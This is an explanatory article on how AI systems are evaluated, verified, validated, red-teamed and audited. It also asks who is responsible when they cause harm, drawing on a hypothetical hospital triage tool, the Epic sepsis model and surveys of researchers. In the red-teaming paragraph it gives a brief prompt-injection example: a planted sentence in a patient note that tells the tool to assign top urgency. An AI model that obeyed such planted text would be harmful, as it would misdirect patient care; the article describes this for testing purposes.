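# Who tests a new AI system, and who is responsible for it

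## The people who make, check and use an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do tasks people associate with intelligence, such as reading text or recognising an image, and that mostly learn those tasks from data. Several groups usually handle a system between the first idea and its daily use. Researchers devise a method, engineers build a product on it, evaluators test it, and an organisation such as a hospital or a bank uses it. Whether the people who invented the system also check it, and whether they are responsible when it does harm, depends on the setting. The original researchers (those who devised the method or trained the first version) seldom do all the checking, and they may never see where the system is used.

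### From a published method to a hospital

In an invented example of how the work is divided, a university group publishes a method that helps a language model keep track of details scattered through a long document. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce its own. The group tries the method on a few public datasets, writes up the results and releases its code, then has little further involvement.

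A large AI company reads the paper and uses the method, along with many others, to train a general-purpose model that can summarise, translate, write code and answer questions. If the model is among the most capable of its time, people in the field call it a frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to a year behind the best. The company's research staff are also original researchers, because they trained the first version of the model, though they did not invent the method. Its engineers then add filters and an interface through which other firms can send text and receive answers. These engineers are implementers, the engineers and companies that turn a method or model into a working product, and at a company like this they may work close to the researchers.

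A medical software firm pays for access to the model and builds a tool for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. When a patient arrives at the emergency department, a nurse types a note, and the tool uses it to assign one of five urgency levels. The firm writes the instructions that go to the model with every note, designs the nurse's screen and sells the tool under its own name. This makes the firm both an implementer and a provider, which is an organisation that places an AI system or model on the market under its own name. The AI company is the provider of the model. The hospital that buys the tool and uses it in its work is the deployer, and its nurses are the end users. European Union law defines both "provider" and "deployer". The patients don't use the tool, but they could be harmed most by a wrong urgency level.

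Other writers divide the chain into fewer groups. Brundage and colleagues reserve "developer" for companies that train frontier models or significantly extend what those models can do, and leave out companies that only build such models into something else. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) separates the companies that build general-purpose AI from the organisations that adopt it. Both schemes would normally put the software firm and the hospital in the same group. That is too coarse for the triage tool, because the firm can rewrite the instructions to the model and the hospital cannot. *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work more finely, with separate entries for the people who design, develop, deploy, operate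 and buy a system, for the managers and directors who oversee it, and for the people it affects.

People along this chain know different things about the model. According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), a model's developer understands it in depth but is unlikely to learn how resellers, service providers and end users employ it, while the end user knows the needs and the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. In the example, the AI company doesn't know which abbreviations the hospital's nurses use, and the hospital doesn't know whether the model learned from text that contained them. Reports of problems have to pass back up the same chain. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that to repair a flaw, a developer needs to know the model, its version and how the user reached it. But a nurse who notices that the tool underrates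 chest pain probably knows only the tool's brand name.

### Kinds of checking

Kalkar and colleagues list checks on the model before release, on the product, on the deployment in a particular place, and on the system once people are using it. For the triage tool, the AI company would naturally check the model, the software firm would check the product, and the hospital would do most of the remaining checks. Five words for checking are common in the field, and people do not always use them the same way.

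Evaluation is the broadest term. NIST uses it for any documented way of determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria, including testing and interviews with users. AI researchers mostly use it for a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, usually on a set of tasks. For example, the AI company evaluates its model when it gives the model two thousand written medical questions and counts the right answers. Nobody can tell from that count how well the triage tool will work, because nurses' notes are messier than exam questions.

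Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Suppose the specification requires one urgency level for every note, within three seconds, and the highest level whenever the note records that the patient is not breathing. The software firm's engineers can run ten thousand notes through the tool and count the breaches, but they cannot prove that no breach will ever occur. NIST notes that formal verification, or mathematical proof, is generally not possible for large models, and that evaluators can often establish only tendencies and likelihoods. Auditors use the word a little differently. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a claim by the firm that it tried the tool on notes from twelve hospitals.

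To validate a system is to check that it does what people need in its real setting. The hospital could run the tool for a month with the urgency levels hidden from the nurses, and afterwards compare those levels with the care that each patient turned out to need. Validation requires knowledge of the use, the context and the organisation's own requirements, as NIST points out. The AI company therefore cannot validate the triage tool by itself, however well it knows the model. A tool can also pass verification and fail validation. Elderly patients with a serious infection may arrive with no fever and few complaints, and if the specification has no line about them, the tool can satisfy every line and still send them to the waiting room. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", the data they hold back while they tune a model. Good results on it do not amount to validation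 in the sense meant here.)

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A red-teamer might add a sentence to an intake note telling the tool to assign the highest urgency, or describe a heart attack entirely in slang, and see whether the urgency level changes. NIST warns that some uses of the term in AI conflict with one another and with its use in other fields, so a company's claim to have "red-teamed" a product means little unless the company also says who attacked what, and for how long.

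An audit covers more than the software. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish jointly, defines it as a process of gathering relevant information and judging objectively how far specified requirements are fulfilled. The auditor therefore has to know the requirements before starting. If the software firm's policy requires new tests after every change to the underlying model, an auditor would read the test records and the complaints log and interview the engineers to establish whether the firm followed the policy. People use the word "audit" in different senses too. The speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk at an AI safety event, had already heard two or three definitions that day, ranging from checks built into computer chips to reviews of corporate practice.

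The results of all five kinds of check go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, use and conditions that the evaluator examined, and should not automatically carry over to another workflow or group of patients. When the AI company replaces its model in the spring, the software firm's verification covers only the old version. If a children's hospital then buys the tool because of the first hospital's month of trials, it is relying on evidence about adults. Whether a check is needed also depends on the use. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may need an independent evaluation.

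### First, second and third parties

NIST recommends, as best practice, keeping the people who build and use a model separate from those who verify and validate it. The reason is familiar from other fields. As the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration says in *Independent Evaluations*, organisations that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders would be.

People who write about AI commonly sort checkers into three groups. In first-party testing, the developer tests its own system. In second-party testing, a body that the developer invites or pays tests it. In third-party testing, a body with no such tie to the developer tests it. "Developer" here means whoever built the system being tested, which for the triage tool is the software firm.

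The older vocabulary of product standards uses the same three labels but defines them differently. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the first party is whoever provides the object being assessed. The second party is someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a purchaser, a consumer organisation, or a regulator acting for the public. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as first party. The two schemes assign the labels differently for the triage tool.

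| Who tests the triage tool | By ISO/IEC's definitions | By who invites or pays |
|---|---|---|
| The software firm's own engineers | First party | First party |
| A consultant whom the firm hires and directs | First party | Second party |
| A laboratory that takes the firm's fee but sets its own method and verdict | Third party, if the firm has no control over it | Second party |
| The hospital, before it buys | Second party | No settled label |
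| A university group that tests the tool uninvited | Third party | Third party |

It is hard to classify the laboratory as independent or not. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and a fee is not necessarily control. Companies in many industries pay the accountants who audit their books, and outsiders still rely on the audits. But a laboratory that hopes for a second contract has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare the arrangement to the credit ratings that banks bought for their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another. Brundage and colleagues add that the bias towards a paying client may be unconscious. A single label is therefore not enough to describe the laboratory, which can be free of the firm's control and still depend on its goodwill.

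Even an unpaid evaluator depends on developers, because they decide who gets access to their models and in what form, a point that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) takes from earlier work on model access. An evaluator who wants to see the next model early therefore has a motive to stay on good terms with its developer. This may be why people in the field disagree about how to classify government institutes. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) counts the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, as a second party. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that an OpenAI speaker described the company's partnerships with such institutes as third-party assessments. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who have nearly the same access inside an AI company as an employee, are even harder to classify.

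Two other uses of "third party" add to the confusion. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies the term to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this could include a colleague from another department. In NIST's list of roles, a third party may be an outside supplier, so for the hospital, the software firm is itself the third party.

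It is safer to treat an assessor's independence as a matter of degree, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) does, and to look at whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the assessor may examine and what they may ask. A laboratory paid by the software firm may well be more independent than an unpaid academic who has only a demonstration version, if the laboratory picks its own test cases, sees the complaints log and can publish a bad result.

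### Two senses of responsibility

Responsibility for the triage tool can mean two things. One is the duty to prevent harm by running the tests, watching the results and withdrawing the tool if they are bad. The other is the duty to answer for harm that has happened, by explaining, apologising, paying compensation or accepting a penalty. Philosophers call these forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility.

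NIST's list of roles mainly covers duties before any harm occurs, and doesn't establish who compensates a patient who is harmed. Designers must make the system lawful and fit for its purpose, deployers must make the decisions that depend on context, and operators must regularly assess its output.

The two senses are connected, because people often decide whom to blame by asking who neglected a duty, but the person who neglected it may not be the one who gets blamed. Suppose the AI company updates its model, and the software firm's test engineer, whose job is to rerun the tests after every update, skips them to meet a deadline. The new version gives chest pain too low an urgency level. A nurse follows the level on the screen, and a man with a heart attack waits two hours. The engineer neglected a duty, but the man's family has never heard of the engineer and complains to the hospital. The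 hospital may have to explain itself in public and pay compensation, and whether it can recover the money from the firm depends on their contract. A supervisor may also question the nurse about a decision that the hospital had told her to leave to the tool.

Those who check the tool may also share responsibility. If a laboratory had certified it, the family's lawyers would want to know what the laboratory had examined. NTIA raises the possibility that auditors could be liable for false assurance. An audit can also help establish who is at fault, because it leaves a record of who tested what and when. Brundage and colleagues point out that such a record may clear a company that behaved well.

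A long chain of organisations makes all this harder. Each one contributed to the wrong urgency level, and perhaps nobody in any of them understood the whole system. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The university group is furthest from the patients. Its method helps determine every level the tool returns, but nobody gave the group a duty towards emergency patients, and it may never learn that the tool exists.

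## What the original researchers test and what they leave to others

Before publishing, the university group in the triage example tested whether its method beat earlier ones. That is a much narrower question than whether a hospital can rely on a product that contains the method. The remaining checks are left to people who work with the method later, and interviews with them suggest that much of this checking never happens.

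### Tests in a research paper

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data before training a model. They train it on one part and test it on the rest, called the held-out data, to help detect whether it has merely memorised its training examples. When data are scarce, they often repeat the process, holding out a different part each time, a method called cross-validation.

Many papers also include results on a benchmark, a public set of tasks with known answers that different groups can use to compare their methods. Some add an ablation study, in which the researchers remove one component at a time and repeat the test. If the university group's method has a new way of storing details and a new training schedule, and the score falls only when the group removes the training schedule, then the new way of storing details contributes little. This finding is useful to other researchers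 but not to a hospital.

The tests in a paper are usually done before any nurse has used the model, and they miss much of what goes wrong later. Held-out notes normally come from the same hospitals and years as the training notes, so a good score doesn't show how well the model will work at a hospital whose nurses write differently, or at the same hospital after it changes its intake form. The researchers rarely measure how long an answer takes when two hundred nurses send notes at once. Unless the paper is about security, they probably don't try to trick the model. They also run the model on its own, so they cannot discover that the surrounding software cuts long notes short.

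Expecting all this of the university group would be unreasonable, because it has no hospital and could not have tested a product that nobody had designed yet. But the group can also get its own part wrong.

### Data leakage

A held-out test is informative only if the model has had no access to the answers. When information about the test answers gets into the training, researchers call it data leakage. Suppose a dataset contains three notes about the same patient, and a random split puts two in the training data and one in the test. The model can then score well by recognising the patient instead of the illness. Leakage can also come from an input that gives the answer away, such as a record of the drug a doctor prescribed for the condition the model is meant to predict. In both cases the score is excellent on the test but falls when the model is used on new patients. Because the only sign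 of the mistake is a good result, the researchers have little reason to look for it.

Other people have found many such errors afterwards. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews in which researchers rechecked published papers in their own fields and found leakage or related faults. The reviewers counted 11 affected papers out of 58 in software engineering, 53 out of 100 in neuropsychiatry, 21 out of 24 in one branch of medicine, and all 62 in a review of radiology. These shares are not a rate for machine learning as a whole, because reviewers may well have chosen topics where they already suspected trouble, and for several fields the paper could list only the number of faulty papers, with no total. Still, the same kind of mistake turned up in fields as far apart as toxicology and satellite imaging, so it is hard to blame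 on a few careless groups.

An error in a published score also misleads engineers who use the score to choose a method. Large language models have a similar problem because their training text comes largely from the internet and may include the benchmark questions and answers.

### From research code to a product

Somebody then has to turn the research code into something that people can use. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations about how this happens. Twenty-three worked mainly on machine learning and nine on software engineering, and the others included managers, operations staff and subject experts. All worked on projects that were already in use or being developed for use. Six of the organisations were big technology companies, but the researchers deliberately recruited most interviewees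 from other organisations.

The organisations divided the work in three main ways. In four organisations, data scientists (the people who build and train the models) gave their training code or a finished model file to the product team, which sometimes had to rewrite the code. In 18, the data scientists also ran the model, and the product team sent it inputs and received predictions through a software interface. In five, one team or one person did everything. The remaining organisation, a startup, had a separate team for putting models into service.

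Data scientists and engineers both lacked information that the other side failed to pass on at the handover. Thirteen of the 28 organisations built the model first and designed a product around it later, so the data scientists often had some data and a goal of high accuracy but no description of the eventual use. Several reported models that did well in development but failed on real inputs, which differed from the data they had received. One had to start from a spreadsheet with 50 rows. In another project, the two teams made different assumptions about the model's inputs and discovered this only late, after a lot of back and forth. Teams also misunderstood each other over the word "performance", which data scientists used to mean accuracy and many engineers took to mean response time. At one organisation, documentation was so poor that when people left, the knowledge of a model and even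 the model itself could be lost.

Data scientists almost always measured accuracy on stored data, but they usually did not feel responsible for testing speed, memory use or fairness because nobody had given them requirements for these. Only two interviewees from model teams had ever received a fairness requirement. Some data scientists said their job ended once they had delivered a model with a measured accuracy. In several organisations, the product team had no plan for testing the whole system either, and a few passed the job to an existing quality department that had never tested a machine-learning product. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how the system behaved in use.

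For the triage tool, this would mean that the AI company has measured the model's accuracy and the software firm has tested its screens and buttons, but nobody has run a few thousand real notes through the finished tool.

Forty-five interviews cannot establish how common any of this is. At several organisations, Nahar and colleagues interviewed only one person, and they spoke to few managers and no clients. Other research mostly agrees with their findings. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024) summarises earlier research at Microsoft, where software teams consistently named collaboration as a difficulty. But it also describes a survey showing that data scientists are not always isolated. In that survey, they took part in every stage of a project, while software engineers kept more to core technical work.

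Those interviews are now about five years old, and companies have since changed some of their practices. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. "Responsible AI" here covers work on fairness, explanation, privacy, safety and similar concerns. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness (whether it works worse for some groups of people than for others). Those who had were often reacting to a public incident or had found a bias by accident. Studies since 2023 describe established procedures, staff with dedicated roles, and teams that look for bias in the training data before they build anything.

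Documentation has also improved since the period from 2018 to 2022, when it was often missing. In one field study, practitioners had not recorded how they chose their inputs and measures, and later had trouble explaining the model's results. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets, and some keep internal databases of user-reported failures that engineers would otherwise not know about. But standards still differ from team to team, it is often unclear who is responsible for documentation, and models change faster than people can update the records. Deng and colleagues found companies in regulated fields such as finance and health care that formally required fairness testing but had not assigned anyone who knew how to do it.

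This evidence is mostly what practitioners say about their own work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two studies included a controlled experiment. About 80 per cent of the studies included participants from the United States, and nine included anyone from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but are not independent of it. The review also focuses on a particular set of concerns. It is good evidence that large companies test for bias more often than they did in 2019, but much weaker evidence that they now test whole products under realistic conditions.

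### When the researcher is also the engineer

University researchers usually hand over their work as a paper and some code, and an engineer who has a question may get no reply. In a product company, the researchers and engineers at least have the same employer. At a frontier company there may be no handover, because one employee can devise a training method, write the code that runs it at full scale, and help fix the model when customers complain.

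The five single-team organisations in Nahar and colleagues' study were a small-scale version of this. Interviewees from big technology companies also said they expected engineering skills from every data scientist they hired. Someone who tests a model they trained knows what was in the data, can often guess why the model fails on a certain kind of input, and doesn't have to document that knowledge for another team. But they bring the same assumptions to both jobs, and no engineer from another team is there to question them. Putting people in one team doesn't guarantee that they talk, either. One organisation had a single team of eight building a health product for a government client, and its only data scientist felt somewhat isolated. Frontier companies have dedicated test teams, which deal with part of this problem.

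The handover has also moved outside the company. The medical software firm uses the frontier model through an interface, much as product teams did in 18 of the 28 organisations, but another company trained the model. One organisation in the study had a similar arrangement with an outside team of four data scientists, and relations were distant and formal. That customer, however, supplied the training data and had the stronger position in negotiations. A small firm that buys access to a general-purpose model supplied none of the data and is one of a great many customers, so it probably has much less influence over what the developer tests or what it reveals about the tests.

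### How often someone else tests the system again

Medicine has the best figures on repeat testing, because researchers there publish their prediction models and other researchers publish checks of them. These checks, called external validation, test a model on data from a source its developers did not use, to find out whether it also works in, say, another hospital or country.

Most of these studies measure accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who had the condition a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

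Siontis and colleagues (2015), in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, followed up 127 newly published models for predicting patients' risk. They found an external validation for 32 of them (25 per cent). For 22 (17 per cent), entirely different researchers had done one. They estimated that a new model had a 16 per cent chance of getting such an independent validation within five years. Accuracy usually fell in external validation, with a median drop in AUC of 0.05. AUC fell by 0.03 or more for 19 models and rose by that much for none.

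The drop was 0.04 when some of the original authors took part in the new test and 0.05 when none did. This suggests that most of the drop came from using new patients rather than from having new people run the test. But the numbers are small, and they don't show whether the original authors would have sought out unfamiliar patients unprompted.

More recent reviews of medical AI have found similar results. They count any test on outside data, no matter who ran it, so their criterion is broader than the one behind the 17 per cent figure.

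| Subject of the review | Studies or models | Tested on outside data |
|---|---|---|
| New clinical risk models (2015) | 127 | 32 (25%) |
| Brain tumours in MRI scans | 213 | 40 (19%) |
| Chronic kidney disease | 169 | 21 (12%) |
| Outcomes of sepsis in intensive care | 75 | 27 (36%) |
| Antimicrobial resistance | about 80 | 36 (45%) |

Some of the outside data were closely related to the training data. According to *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, most of the 40 brain-tumour studies used another public benchmark, for example by training on the 2020 edition of a dataset and testing on the 2021 edition. Tests on patients from several independent hospitals were rare. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* lists 136 kidney studies with no clearly identifiable independent test data. In intensive care, *Artificial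 Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* identifies only three studies with evidence from patients followed forward in time rather than from old records. The review of antimicrobial resistance, *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, is more favourable. In 31 of its 36 studies, the outside data came from another institution or a separately assembled dataset. However, almost 9 per cent of all the studies it appraised used the terms "external validation" or "independent" wrongly.

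A low rate of external validation is not necessarily a problem. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for researchers, argues that a model may not need immediate external validation if its developers tested it properly on a large dataset that represents the intended patients. The guide also criticises journals that refuse papers without external validation, because this can push researchers to run meaningless tests on whatever small dataset is available. Many published models never reach a patient, so leaving them unchecked does little harm, but that isn't true of a model that hundreds of hospitals already use.

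### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health records to a large share of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill quickly. The model gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes, and a high score sets off an alert. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on data from three sites, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

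Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's records and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert level the researchers examined, it flagged 18 per cent of stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Alerts are most useful for patients whom doctors have not yet treated, but the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

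Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to two of Epic's choices rather than to calculation errors. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its start from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In effect, Epic had tested whether the model could predict which sepsis cases clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

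The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by repeating that suspicion, which comes close to leakage. Epic's figure could be correct by Epic's own definition and still not give a hospital the information it needed, which is the difference between verification and validation.

Epic's first sepsis model also fell short of its advertised accuracy at hospitals outside Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined the published results from 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a wider range of outside results, from 0.47 to 0.83,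 so a few hospitals did see the accuracy Epic had advertised. Epic's other tools varied in how closely outside results matched its own. Its index for end-of-life care had a combined AUC of 0.76 in outside tests and 0.89 in Epic's, while its index that warns of a patient getting worse had 0.79 in outside tests and 0.80 in Epic's. A developer's own figure can therefore hold up in outside tests, but a hospital could not have known in advance which of Epic's figures would.

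Epic's second version of the sepsis model, released in 2022, changed the features that critics had objected to and let each hospital adjust the model using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan's result was below that range, and only slightly. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84. The study used the same visits and the same definition of sepsis for both versions, so a change in the test can't explain the improvement.

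The new version still needs a lot of local work. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one hospital system would have had to set the alert level at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a setting copied from elsewhere could be badly wrong. At that detection rate, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The headline AUC treats each visit as a single case, and when Wong and colleagues judged every score separately over the whole stay, it fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. The model is unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan this excluded 30 per cent of the sepsis cases from the test.

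All four systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results don't apply to a hospital that installs it without that adjustment. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts save lives. The researchers recommend that every hospital test the model locally. Epic says that 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

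## How researchers see their own responsibility

Epic built and sold its sepsis model, so it was clearly Epic's job to respond to the Michigan study. The university group in the triage example has no product or customers, and its responsibility to the hospital's patients is much less clear. In interviews and surveys since 2019, most researchers have accepted duties about how they do their research, but many expect companies, governments or users to deal with what happens afterwards.

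### What researchers say in interviews

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, an interviewer put several arguments about the dangers of advanced AI to 97 machine-learning researchers. Ninety-two were chosen from researchers who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and colleagues had recommended the other five as experts. One argument was that highly intelligent systems would not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. The researchers were divided. A common reply from those who disagreed was that people would test such systems, catch the problems and add safeguards before release. Others expected developers to solve these problems in the normal course of their work.

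Of the 55 researchers who said whether they would work on the problem themselves, 13 were potentially interested. The others said that the problem was not theirs to solve, because they had other priorities and skills, or that they were too far from the most advanced research to help. Many assumed that AI companies or governments were already dealing with it, or soon would be. This count probably overstates interest, because the interviewer often skipped the question with people who had rejected the earlier arguments. The analysts also hoped to recruit researchers to safety work, and some of their categories combined different kinds of replies.

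Researchers who reply that people will test the system are predicting what others will do. Nahar and colleagues' interviews give a reason to doubt that prediction, since at several organisations nobody had planned to test the whole product.

Researchers who study general principles feel even further from the consequences. At a German research cluster, 21 of them, from doctoral students to professors, took part in seven focus groups. Most worked on computer vision or robotics. They could explain how their projects might improve a model or an experiment, but found it hard to describe any effect on society. A postdoctoral researcher measured success in small technical steps even on a project meant to lead to robots that would work with patients. Several participants thought someone would eventually misuse their results, whatever the researchers did.

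The same people readily accepted duties that depended only on their own conduct, such as working carefully, publishing openly and treating experimental subjects well. They took forward-looking responsibility for their research but very little backward-looking responsibility for its results. The interviews covered only one institution, and some participants may have held back because the interviewers were their colleagues and doctoral students were speaking in front of their supervisors.

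People who work closer to products find the harms easier to imagine. For a 2020 paper, Orr and Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia, who easily described what could go wrong but were unsure who should be responsible for it. They accepted some responsibility themselves and assigned the rest to the employers and lawmakers who set the rules for their work, to users, and to systems that changed after release. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) describes developers who wanted to prevent harm but ultimately left the main responsibility with users. One developer, who worked on health care, felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users.

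### Engineers and their own components

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) also found that people's closeness to the final use of a system affected how responsible they felt. It drew on interviews with 27 people who build AI, including employees of eight companies, university researchers and contributors to open-source projects. The interviewees accepted that AI could do harm, but usually thought preventing it was the job of someone else along the chain.

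Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that engineers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also lets engineers treat their responsibility as ending with their own part. One researcher had devised a general procedure for improving models and said its applications were potentially endless. He saw no way to abuse it beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another interviewee had built a demonstration translation system from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because it came from an open-source project, or for biased translations, because the client who deployed the service would have final responsibility. He also assumed that the next engineer would already know about bias.

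Interviewees felt more responsible the closer their work was to a particular use, since a finished product has fewer possible uses and its maker can choose the customers. But the work was still divided, and a technical lead at a company that sold virtual-reality software to the defence industry was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users for him. Interviewees also described more ordinary obstacles. One had no working time set aside for responsible AI, and some teams had contractors do the ethics paperwork, including the model card, a short document that describes a model and its limits.

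These attitudes could change when somebody saw for themselves how a system would be used. A client asked one team for "object tracking", and an engineer who watched the client's videos realised that the objects were garment workers on 15-hour shifts. The system might have recorded a resting worker as idle. Her team kept delaying the project until the client went away. She may have been the only person on the team who had looked at the data.

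Twenty-seven interviews, 26 of them with men, cannot show how common these attitudes are. Recent work often repeats the finding without retesting it. For example, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the same interviews to support its point that people take responsibility only for the components they control.

### What the surveys add

Surveys cover many more people in less detail. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had papers accepted at one of two top conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Fifty-nine per cent agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, defined as a serious and informed discussion of the ethics of publishing the work. NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, went beyond discussion in 2020, when it required authors to submit impact statements and rejected four papers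 on ethical grounds.

Of the same group, 84 per cent thought researchers must always share an outline of their methods, but only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model. Risk could explain the difference, but so could cost or commercial secrecy. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Only 17 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and those who said they would resign might not do so.

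Concern about safety in general is widespread. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 68 per cent of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 70 per cent of respondents to a 2023 survey wanted the same for safety research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that safety researchers agreed much more strongly than the others. However, researchers who want more safety research may still regard it as a colleague's job.

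University College London asked about responsibility more directly in the summer of 2024. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed replies from 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because people who develop a technology have often found it easy to leave responsibility for its impacts to the users.

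The result may be consistent with the interviews, though it seems to contradict them. "People who create AI systems" could mean a company, so a professor who publishes methods can agree without accepting personal responsibility. When respondents named the one thing that most worried them about AI, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a system leaves the researchers' hands. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a division of moral labour, with scientists responsible for research and society responsible for uses. About 4 per cent of the people invited replied, and 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey gives only a limited view of the people who train frontier models.

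The public and researchers disagree on who should be responsible for safe use, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey. In YouGov polling about AI systems that go rogue, 55 to 58 per cent of Britons in each age group put most of the blame on the AI company. Among people over 65, 21 per cent mainly blamed individual researchers or engineers, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of younger people.

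### The case for limited responsibility

Researchers who accept little responsibility for later uses of their work usually argue that they cannot foresee those uses, that they cannot control them, or that someone else would publish the same result anyway.

Nobody could reasonably expect the university group to list in advance every use of its method, which could end up in a triage tool, a search engine for lawyers or a system that reads people's private messages. But researchers can often foresee a kind of use without knowing who will attempt it. For example, a professor in the German focus groups described how work on recognising emotions in faces could contribute to surveillance cameras in city streets. Some consequences, such as the harm from a score inflated by data leakage, hardly depend on the use.

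The group also loses control once the paper is out, and European law largely exempts research from the duties it places on products. Still, people can make a harmful use harder even when they can't prevent it. One team in Widder and Nafus's study had a tool that detected whether a picture contained a face, and removed parts that would have made it too easy to identify the person. A determined user could still train a system to do that, but would have to do more of the work. Employees can also sometimes influence their company's choices by acting together. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer-vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google did not renew the contract.

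The argument that someone else would publish is hardest to answer when several groups are close to the same result. As another German professor pointed out, if 99 scientists out of 100 hold back, the remaining one is enough. Holding back also prevents other researchers from checking the result. A delay may still give people time to prepare. In 2019, OpenAI released only a smaller version of its text generator GPT-2 at first because it feared malicious use, and released the full model eight months later. It is hard to know whether the delay prevented any harm. The argument applies only to the decision to publish, so it does not excuse careless testing.

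### Douglas on the consequences of error

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argues that somebody has to think about the consequences of mistakes in research, and that scientists cannot leave this to others without giving up much of their independence. She developed the argument in papers from 2000 and 2003 and in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She starts from everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent about harm that a reasonable person would foresee, and argues that being a scientist does not cancel that duty.

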